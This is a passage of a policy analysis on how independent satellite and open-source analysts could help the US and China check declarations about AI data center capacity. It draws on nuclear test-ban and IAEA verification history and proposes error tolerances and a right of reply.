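Even independent analysts usually have to buy their images. Epoch AI orders most of its sharp images through SkyWatch, a Canadian marketplace, from suppliers such as Vantor, an American company, and Airbus, a European one. It also uses Google Earth and the European Union's free Sentinel-2 images. All of these suppliers are in North America or Europe.

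Western satellite imagery companies have close ties to Western governments, some of which are important customers. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Vantor does business with the US and allied governments. Governments also regulate the industry. An American company needs a federal license to operate imaging satellites, and the government can order it to limit what it collects or sells for national security or foreign policy reasons. The French government has comparable legal powers over satellite operators in France.

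Access to satellite images can change quickly, as it did during the 2026 war with Iran. The day after American and Israeli forces began their attack, Planet Labs, an American company with about 200 satellites, sent out links to images of the damage. It later announced a 14-day delay for images of some parts of the Middle East. On April 5, the US government asked American companies to restrict access to images of sensitive areas and delay commercial releases, according to Asia Society's *China 5*.

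A two-week delay in the release of satellite images would hardly affect the checking of a notice that gives only a calendar quarter. A longer restriction would be a serious problem, especially during a crisis between the United States and China, when both governments would most want outside evidence. Analysts who lost access to high-resolution images could still follow construction with coarser images from Sentinel-2, but they could no longer count cooling fans.

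Satellite companies can also withhold images without a government request, because they have no duty to release them promptly. Scientific American illustrates what the public could lose with the New York Times's use of satellite images to confirm that an errant American strike had hit an elementary school in Iran. That report is a better test of willingness to publish unwelcome findings than anything in the data center field, where American analysts have mostly contradicted companies. The nearest equivalent is the estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the US Commerce Department's figure for all of China.

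Still, no single country can block all sales of commercial satellite images. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton University, calculates that commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours. Chinese companies also sell images in which each pixel covers about half a meter of ground, sharp enough to tell most large data centers from warehouses. If Chinese and American suppliers both photographed a disputed site, each government could compare the pictures.

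### A Chinese analyst and Western satellites

An analyst's nationality doesn't show where the images came from. In late February 2026, MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that makes software for analyzing satellite images, began publishing sharp pictures of American aircraft and bases in the Middle East. MizarVision has no satellites of its own and refused to say who had supplied each picture, yet many observers took the pictures as a display of Chinese spying power.

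Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy center at Peking University, said he was "100% sure" that the pictures had not come from Chinese satellites. He explained in Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, that an image's timestamp, viewing angle and ground geometry limit where the satellite could have been, and that anyone can compare those positions with published orbits. Hu concluded that American and European satellites had taken the pictures. He also argued that the pictures' resolution matched that of Western satellites, but this is weaker evidence because Chinese companies also sell high-resolution images.

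The US House Select Committee on China, one of Beijing's harshest critics in Washington, then used Hu's finding. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, cited Hu in an April 13 letter to Pete Hegseth. The committee had also worked with a satellite expert to simulate whether Airbus satellites could have taken the pictures. Planet Labs said MizarVision was not a client and the images had not come from its satellites. The committee concluded that Airbus was very likely the supplier. That remains an allegation, and it is unclear whether MizarVision bought the images directly or through a reseller.

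An American committee accepted a technical finding from Hu, a professor at a Chinese state university, which is encouraging for outside analysis. It could accept the finding because his method used public orbital data that its own expert could check. Hu had also published a conclusion unwelcome to some Chinese commentators, who had presented the pictures as proof of their country's progress. But his finding suited the committee, which wanted to stop a Western supplier from helping a Chinese firm. It is less clear whether the committee would have accepted a finding from him that embarrassed the United States.

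MizarVision would be a poor choice as a neutral analyst. Asia Society describes it as one of several companies with ties to China's armed forces, though according to Pekingnology, its secrecy may simply have been a young company's way of getting attention. In either case, a government can't properly check a picture without knowing which satellite took it. Software can now alter images convincingly, so an analyst who wanted both governments to accept a picture of a data center would need to name the supplier and give the exact time it was taken.

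### Unequal access to records

American data centers leave more public records than Chinese ones. Analysts can use air permits, property records, utility statements and stock market filings, and SemiAnalysis also requests documents under freedom of information laws. A researcher in Beijing can read many of the same files online. The records have gaps because developers sometimes ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes apply for permits through shell companies, as the Omaha site shows.

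In China, outsiders can find fewer records and face greater risks in looking for them. Since July 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. This wording is so broad that a Chinese researcher might hesitate to help a foreign group collect facts about a data center. Authorities have also restricted foreign access to some company and procurement records.

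For Huawei's site in Horinger, Epoch AI could cite a local government announcement about one building. It also mentions a report that the campus might eventually grow to 50 buildings in a second phase, which nobody has confirmed. At an American site, a permit application might have settled how many buildings the owner planned.

Publishing a source can also destroy it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that Chinese websites that foreign researchers had cited have lost content or carried malware. The paper therefore omits its search method for China and details that would identify Chinese systems, but invites readers to ask for the method privately. This is a reasonable way to protect sources, but it makes the Chinese part of the work harder to repeat than the American part. A Chinese official could reasonably object to an accusation based on an unpublished method.

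The analysts' data covers American companies better than Chinese ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that by early 2025 its dataset included 43 percent of Meta's computing capacity and 20 percent of Microsoft's, but described its coverage of Chinese companies as particularly poor. The dataset included about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for China, compared with 20 to 37 percent of all H100s. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, showed only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributed this to the limits of open sources.

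Most of the analysts are Western, but they can see more of what happens in the United States than in China, so they are more likely to catch a false American claim than a false Chinese one. China might find that reassuring. The US government might reasonably object that outside checks would expose its own companies more than their Chinese rivals. China could also complain that because analysts see few of its sites, the rest are more open to suspicion.

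### Chinese groups and reactions to Western estimates

China has experts who could do this work. Hu also directs the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a group that follows military activity at sea, and the House committee called him one of China's foremost satellite imagery analysts. Identifying which satellite took a picture requires different training from estimating a data center's cooling, but both rely on evidence that others can inspect. No Chinese organization appears to publish a database of American AI data centers comparable to Epoch AI's, though Chinese companies or ministries may well have private ones.

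Much of the Western work on Chinese computing has a clear political purpose, which makes it harder for Beijing to accept. ChinaTalk offers its estimate as a tool for policymakers and argues that the US government needs to know how China is "using and abusing" computing capacity. McGuire combines his figures with a recommendation and warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI makes no such recommendation, but the title of its Horinger report refers to "China's compute gap", and a Chinese reader could take the report as a scorecard in a race.

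An estimate made for a particular purpose can still be accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China may be close to an official Chinese total, so the two sides may disagree less about the amount of computing power than about what it means.

Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, objects that some Western accounts pay too much attention to individual chips and too little to whole systems. Huawei connects large numbers of weaker chips through fast optical links, and Liao thinks analysts should judge what the combined system can do. H100-equivalents don't measure this, because they only add up the chips' peak speeds. But this omission affects estimates for both China and the United States, so it would make China look weaker than it is only if Huawei's systems used a larger share of their peak speed than American ones. Checking that would require measurements from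 real training runs.

Chinese technology commentary also uses Western findings when they are favorable. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called China's progress in domestic computing power "impressive" and cited a Financial Times report on Huawei's chip factories. Writers on both sides seem willing to use foreign sources that support their argument. It would be more convincing if a Chinese official accepted an outside estimate that showed a Chinese statement was wrong, but no such case is known.

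### Whether public maps help attackers

A government could also reject the analysts because it thinks their work is dangerous. A large data center depends on a few substations, cooling plants and turbines, and a labeled image shows where they are. Epoch AI's picture of Abilene outlines all three in different colors. Such an image could help saboteurs, especially a small group without satellites or trained analysts of its own.

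The closest case in 2026 involved military bases rather than data centers. The House committee's letter warned that satellite images could further endanger American troops, and the government's request to image companies had a similar aim. Because troops and aircraft move, a recent picture of them can be much more useful to an attacker than an old one. A two-week delay would do little to protect a data center, which doesn't move.

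Defenders of public maps reply that many people already have access to the information. According to TechSpot, Denain told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that most people lack. Anyone who can pay may be able to buy details of thousands of sites from SemiAnalysis. Owners and utilities also publish some of the same facts. In July 2024, more than a year before Epoch AI opened its database, the Memphis utility released a satellite image marking two substations serving Colossus, according to the Federation of American Scientists study.

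The reply is strongest for attacks by governments, which have their own satellites and would learn little from a public database. It is weaker for small groups, because collecting scattered facts and labeling them saves an attacker work. Analysts could reduce the risk by publishing a site's capacity without outlining its most vulnerable equipment. However, that would make the estimate harder to repeat, so a rival government would have to trust the analysts more.

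## How outside findings could enter dealings between states

A government can use an outside analyst's work without believing the analyst is neutral. Governments have done so for decades in nuclear arms control, where private groups have measured explosions, found missile silos and estimated warhead numbers. Some of this work helped those governments, and some was badly wrong.

### American seismologists at a Soviet test site

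In the mid-1980s, American officials were arguing about whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted a ban, decided to show that verification was possible. On May 28, 1986, it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

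Seismic stations near a test site can record underground explosions too small for distant stations to detect. That summer, American scientists set up instruments at three places around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Cochran (1990), who conceived the project, told a Senate committee in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that Americans and Soviets staffed the stations together, so neither side had to take the other's word for a reading. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the first-year cost at $2.4 million.

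The scientists could test the stations on chemical explosions of known size, which the Soviet side set off near the test site. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment shows a clear recording, made 255 kilometers away, of a ten-ton explosion. Data center analysts have rarely been able to check their methods this way.

A government can welcome outside observers and still control what they observe. The Soviet leadership saw an advantage in the project. The CPSU Central Committee endorsed it on July 9, 1986, and ordered the party's propaganda department to promote it with an interview in Pravda and a television report (*CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). But the Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests at the time, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could monitor any later tests.

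The US government was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring method. The seismologists visited the United States that November but did not see the sites.

The project outlasted these disputes. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey took over the American side, with government money. The verification rules the two governments had negotiated by 1990 named three stations in the Soviet Union for American use. Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, had started under NRDC's agreement with the Academy.

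### Mistaken accusations about Soviet tests

The same dispute shows the risk of a government reading too much into an uncertain measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from stations outside the Soviet Union, and 95 percent of those estimates were within a factor of two. They could therefore estimate a permitted 150-kiloton test at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

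The estimates were also too high on average. American scientists had derived their formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. Waves travel better through the rock under Kazakhstan, so the same explosion looks larger there. An American test in Alaska in 1965 had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300 (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

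In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink worked for the university consortium and Paine for NRDC, so both had a stake in the argument. But the Office of Technology Assessment also found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, and *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) traced the accusations to the same neglect of geology.

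In 1988, with Soviet scientists watching in Nevada, the CORRTEX system measured an American nuclear test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. US officials said the test was below the limit, and the Soviet seismic estimate of 140 kilotons supported them.

Analysts of data centers could make a similar systematic error. If a cooling model worked well for American equipment but gave estimates that were too high for a common type of Chinese chiller, every Chinese site with that chiller would look larger than it is. Averaging many such estimates would not remove the error.

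### Silos under inflatable domes

In 2021, analysts outside government found two large fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northwestern China. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how the search began. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a short Chinese state television video to locate a training area where builders had covered new silos with inflatable domes. The domes kept off the weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were so distinctive that analysts could look for them elsewhere.

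Decker Eveleth, then about to start graduate school, found 120 of these shelters near Yumen in images from Planet Labs. The images showed details only down to about three meters, but they covered a huge area almost every day. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth describe shelters about three kilometers apart, circular holes visible before the covers went up, and trenches connecting possible control centers to ten silos each. They first said construction began after February 2021, but corrected this when older images showed work in March 2020.

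Korda and Kristensen announced a second field, near Hami, that July. A third, in Inner Mongolia, became public in August, but *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) credits that announcement to a US Air Force research institute. By Korda's count, the three fields have room for 320 silos.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly endorsed the findings. It said the public had discovered what it had been "saying all along", according to Defense News' *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos*. It also rejected a suggestion in Chinese media that the sites were wind farms. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* noted that the Pentagon had released no images of its own. The outside findings let the Pentagon make its case without revealing what its satellites could do.

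Strategic Command could compare the findings with secret intelligence, so its endorsement is some evidence that they were accurate. But it also had reason to welcome them, because it had been warning about China's arsenal for years and wanted money for new American weapons. China's foreign ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. The US State Department urged Beijing to discuss ways to reduce the risk of an arms race, but in late 2025 a draft Pentagon report found that China still had no desire for arms control talks (Ali, 2025, *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields*).

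The images also couldn't show how many missiles China would put in the silos. Lewis thought China might move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker wouldn't know which to hit. The Federation of American Scientists calculated in *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* that China's long-range missiles could carry as many as 415 warheads if every new silo held a missile with one warhead, or more than 875 if each missile carried three. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported that, more than four years after the discovery, the Pentagon thought China had probably loaded more than 100 silos.

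### Three thousand warheads that did not exist

A decade earlier, an outside estimate of China's arsenal had gone badly wrong. Phillip Karber of Georgetown University and his students spent three years collecting material on the tunnels that protect China's missiles. Their 2011 study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) estimated about 240.

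Kristensen checked the claim against the supply of nuclear material, much as analysts check claims about AI chips against factory output. By his calculation, 3,000 warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, while China had about 1.8 tons. He also found that the Georgetown study had counted missiles that carried conventional explosives. At one supposed missile base near Kunming, he laid a picture of a launcher over the satellite image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it.

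Jeffrey Lewis and his colleague Gregory Kulacki investigated the source of the large numbers. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Karber had relied on Chinese blog posts that repeated a 1995 internet bulletin board discussion, which was based on a summary of a Hong Kong magazine article. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the article. Its figures appeared to come from a 1986 article by an American, so Karber had probably cited an old American estimate as Chinese evidence. Lewis's account is openly hostile, but it names the documents, so readers can check them.

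Karber himself said that he had no idea how many warheads China had, and that nobody else in arms control did either. The tunnels were real, but the Carnegie Endowment (2011) argued that a country afraid of attack might build them to protect a small arsenal.

Government experts didn't accept Karber's estimate. Kristensen reported in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* that General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, said in August 2012 that China had "several hundred" warheads. Congress still acted on the tunnels. The Washington Free Beacon reported that a House subcommittee had already drafted a requirement for a study of how to attack them and an alternative assessment of China's nuclear program. A law signed in January 2013 ordered Strategic Command to report on whether American conventional and nuclear forces could neutralize the tunnels,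 according to a Defense News report relayed by the China Speakers Bureau. It is hard to show how much Karber's estimate influenced Congress, but his study had made the tunnels famous.

Kristensen's own methods have been more accurate. He and Robert Norris had estimated that the US stockpile held 5,100 warheads before the government declassified the real number, 5,113, in 2010. But the United States publishes far more about its weapons than China does, so this result doesn't show how accurate his estimates for China are.

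### How the nuclear agency uses outside information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a regular procedure for combining outside information with what governments declare. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to it. Its inspectors visit the declared sites, compare the records with the material they find, and install seals and cameras. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more and let inspectors visit more places.

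IAEA staff compare a country's declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers, news reports and intelligence from member governments. If something doesn't fit, they ask the country to explain it and may ask for a visit. Outside analysts' findings can therefore prompt an inquiry but don't settle it.

In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images of Natanz in Iran and identified the site as a uranium enrichment plant. *Crowd-Sourcing the Treaty Verification Problem* (Aftergood, 2015) recounts the case from a study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The identification was correct, and officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the site in February 2003. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, did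 not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, after more than two years of inspections and Iranian explanations.

The IAEA's staff report what they have found and whether they can confirm a country's declarations. The Board decides whether the country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring, which means gathering information, from verification, which means judging whether a party has complied. They expect outsiders to do more and more monitoring but think only governments can judge compliance.

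North Korea shows how much the procedure depends on access. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since used satellite images and other open sources to follow activity at known sites. The agency can report that a reactor seems to be running, but it can't confirm what the reactor produces. No international body has even the access to AI development that the IAEA once had to North Korea's nuclear sites.

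### What studies of AI verification expect from outsiders

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly assume that governments or an international body would do the checking. In a 2024 study of verification methods, Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing as national technical means, along with other methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Chip tracking and data center inspections fall into other groups because they need hardware rules or the country's permission.

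In a 2025 working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people, including whistleblowers. They give satellites and open sources a supporting role in the search for hidden data centers. Scher and Thiergart also treat satellite images as one source of evidence among several. Under either approach, a government could buy outside analysts' data or read their reports, but the analysts would have no official standing.

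No public proposal from 2026 appears to give non-state analysts a formal role in dealings between Washington and Beijing. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends satellite imagery for future AI agreements, but governments could use that tool without outside help.

### Four ways to handle the 500 MW notice

Outside findings about the example notice could reach the two governments by at least four routes. Two are already in use, as analysts publish without an invitation and governments cite them. The other two in the table are hypothetical arrangements for AI, adapted from the nuclear cases.

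| Route | Nuclear example | Status for AI | Who judges the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts publish unasked | Silo fields | Already possible | Anyone who reads the finding |
| Each government cites analysts | Strategic Command on the silo fields | Already possible | Each government separately |
| Joint panel or paired institutes | NRDC and the Soviet Academy | Hypothetical | The institutes report, and the governments judge |
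| International body uses outside findings as one input | IAEA | Hypothetical | The body reports, and its member states judge |

Suppose the third quarter has ended and an analyst estimates that the site has 340 MW of IT power. The recipient would see that same estimate whether the notice is true and the analyst has missed part of the cooling plant, or the notice is false and the site has only 300 MW.

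Outside estimates of a site's power are typically within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times in five. At that accuracy, about 7 percent of estimates for a site correctly declared at 500 MW would be 340 MW or lower. An estimate of 340 MW is about 2.6 times as likely from a 300 MW site as from a 500 MW one. If those were the only possibilities and the state receiving the notice had put the chance that it was false at 10 percent, the estimate should raise that to about 23 percent. At that level, the state would have good reason to ask questions but only weak grounds for an accusation.

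**Analysts publish unasked.** If the notice is true, a mistaken report from an analyst may lead to headlines about a missing third of the site. The operator can correct the mistake, as Oracle's post corrected Epoch AI's figure for Abilene, but some readers will remember only the headlines. If the notice is false, the recipient can use the report to decide where to point its own satellites. The sender can ignore the report, much as China's foreign ministry avoided discussing Hami. This route is fast and requires no permission, but nobody has to answer the analyst.

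**Each government cites the analysts.** The recipient might quote the 340 MW figure in a diplomatic complaint. If the notice is false, the recipient can press the sender without revealing secret intelligence. Korda reports that diplomats have found outside estimates of nuclear arsenals useful for the same reason. But if the notice is true, the recipient has made a false accusation in its own name, which is harder to withdraw than an analyst's blog post. Each government can also choose the estimate that suits it. The sender could answer with another analyst's figure of 480 MW, and neither side would learn much.

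**A joint panel or paired institutes examine the site.** Each government could name an institute, and both would work from the same images, map and list of buildings. If the notice is true, the sender's institute can show its partner the cooling equipment that the analyst missed, and the two can publish a corrected estimate. If it is false, the sender may press its institute to defend the 500 MW figure, but the institutes would then have to explain their disagreement in detail, for example by saying how many chillers each had counted, and other analysts could check those details.

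Each government has its own analyst watching the other side, so this arrangement doesn't require a neutral one. It does require both governments to keep cooperating. NRDC's experience suggests that either could obstruct the work by refusing visas or limiting what the institutes may observe. The people involved also face a risk. JASON warned that a government might interpret open-source work as espionage.

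An international body could use the finding as one input. It would ask the sender to explain the low estimate and could request a visit. If the notice is true, an inspector can confirm it by looking at the indoor equipment or the electricity meter. If it is false, the sender has to refuse the visit or let the inspector discover that the site has 300 MW, and either would be better evidence than the original estimate. But the two countries would first have to create such a body and give it access to some of their most valuable data centers. That would be a large step for the United States and China, which, as recognized nuclear powers, have accepted only limited IAEA inspections of their own facilities.

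The paired institutes would be the best way to handle a notice from an honest sender without creating a new international organization. If the sender is dishonest and refuses all cooperation, the recipient still has to rely on its own intelligence and on what analysts publish on their own initiative.

### Agreeing on a tolerance

With any of these routes, the governments would have to decide how large a difference deserves a complaint. If they decide only after an estimate comes out, each will favor the limit that helps its case.

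The test ban treaty's "whoops" clause, as negotiators called it, allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year because weapon designers couldn't predict the exact size of an explosion. An agreement about AI notices could similarly allow for an opening that slips by a month because an electrical transformer arrives late. But the clause covered only mistakes by the country that held the test. It didn't settle how the other country should interpret a seismic estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two, which was the question the two governments argued about in the 1980s.

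To allow for the analyst's errors, the governments could agree on a range around the declared figure. The table shows how often a single estimate would fall outside each of three such ranges, under the same assumptions about errors as before.

| Tolerance around 500 MW | Site really has 500 MW | Site really has 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.4 (357–700 MW) | 20% | 75% |
| Factor of 1.7 (294–850 MW) | 4% | 47% |
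| Factor of 2 (250–1,000 MW) | 1% | 24% |

A country that sent ten honest notices a year could expect about two to fail with the narrowest range. With the widest range, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of any failing, but three out of four notices claiming 500 MW for a 300 MW site would pass. The real false-alarm rate would be somewhat higher in every row, because analysts sometimes misidentify equipment altogether.

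One solution is to use two limits. If an estimate fell outside the factor of 1.4, the recipient would ask the sender about it privately. A formal complaint would need further evidence unless the estimate fell outside the factor of 2. The 340 MW estimate would lead to a private question. The sender could answer with a list of buildings, photographs of indoor chillers or an invitation to visit, and the recipient would judge the notice by both the answer and the estimate.

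The governments could also help analysts reduce their errors. As part of the joint experiments of 1988, the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past nuclear tests so that American scientists could adjust their formula for estimating yields. China and the United States could each disclose the actual power of a few existing data centers. Analysts would learn whether their models overestimated or underestimated power in each country, although a dishonest government might mislead them by choosing unusual sites.

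### A right of reply and the cost of a false alarm

The sender should have a chance to respond before anyone uses an estimate to accuse it. Analysts could send it the images and their count of the cooling equipment, wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and then publish its answer beside their own figure. If the analysts had missed a building, the sender could point it out. A dishonest sender would gain some time, but 30 days is too short to build the missing 200 MW. Without a deadline, the sender could delay publication indefinitely by asking for more time.

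A reply helps only if the other side is prepared to change its mind. The Carter administration privately raised the high seismic readings with Moscow, which strongly rejected the claims. American scientists later accepted that their formula needed correcting, but the accusations continued through the 1980s because the official correction was too small.

Those accusations helped delay the treaty's approval. The Senate didn't approve it until 1990, more than 14 years after the two countries had begun to observe it. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main reason was that the Reagan and Bush administrations didn't want further limits on testing, and that doubts about verification gave them an argument. An official who disliked the US-China dialogue on AI could use the 340 MW estimate in the same way, even if the analyst had stated the margin of error clearly.

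A false alarm could also discourage a government from sending notices at all. If a government told the truth about its 500 MW site and was publicly accused anyway, it might reasonably conclude that it would have been better off saying nothing. Missing a false notice is harmful too, since the recipient might speed up its own construction to match 200 MW of capacity that doesn't exist. But the recipient could correct that mistake when better evidence arrived, whereas it might find it much harder to persuade an offended government to resume sending notices.
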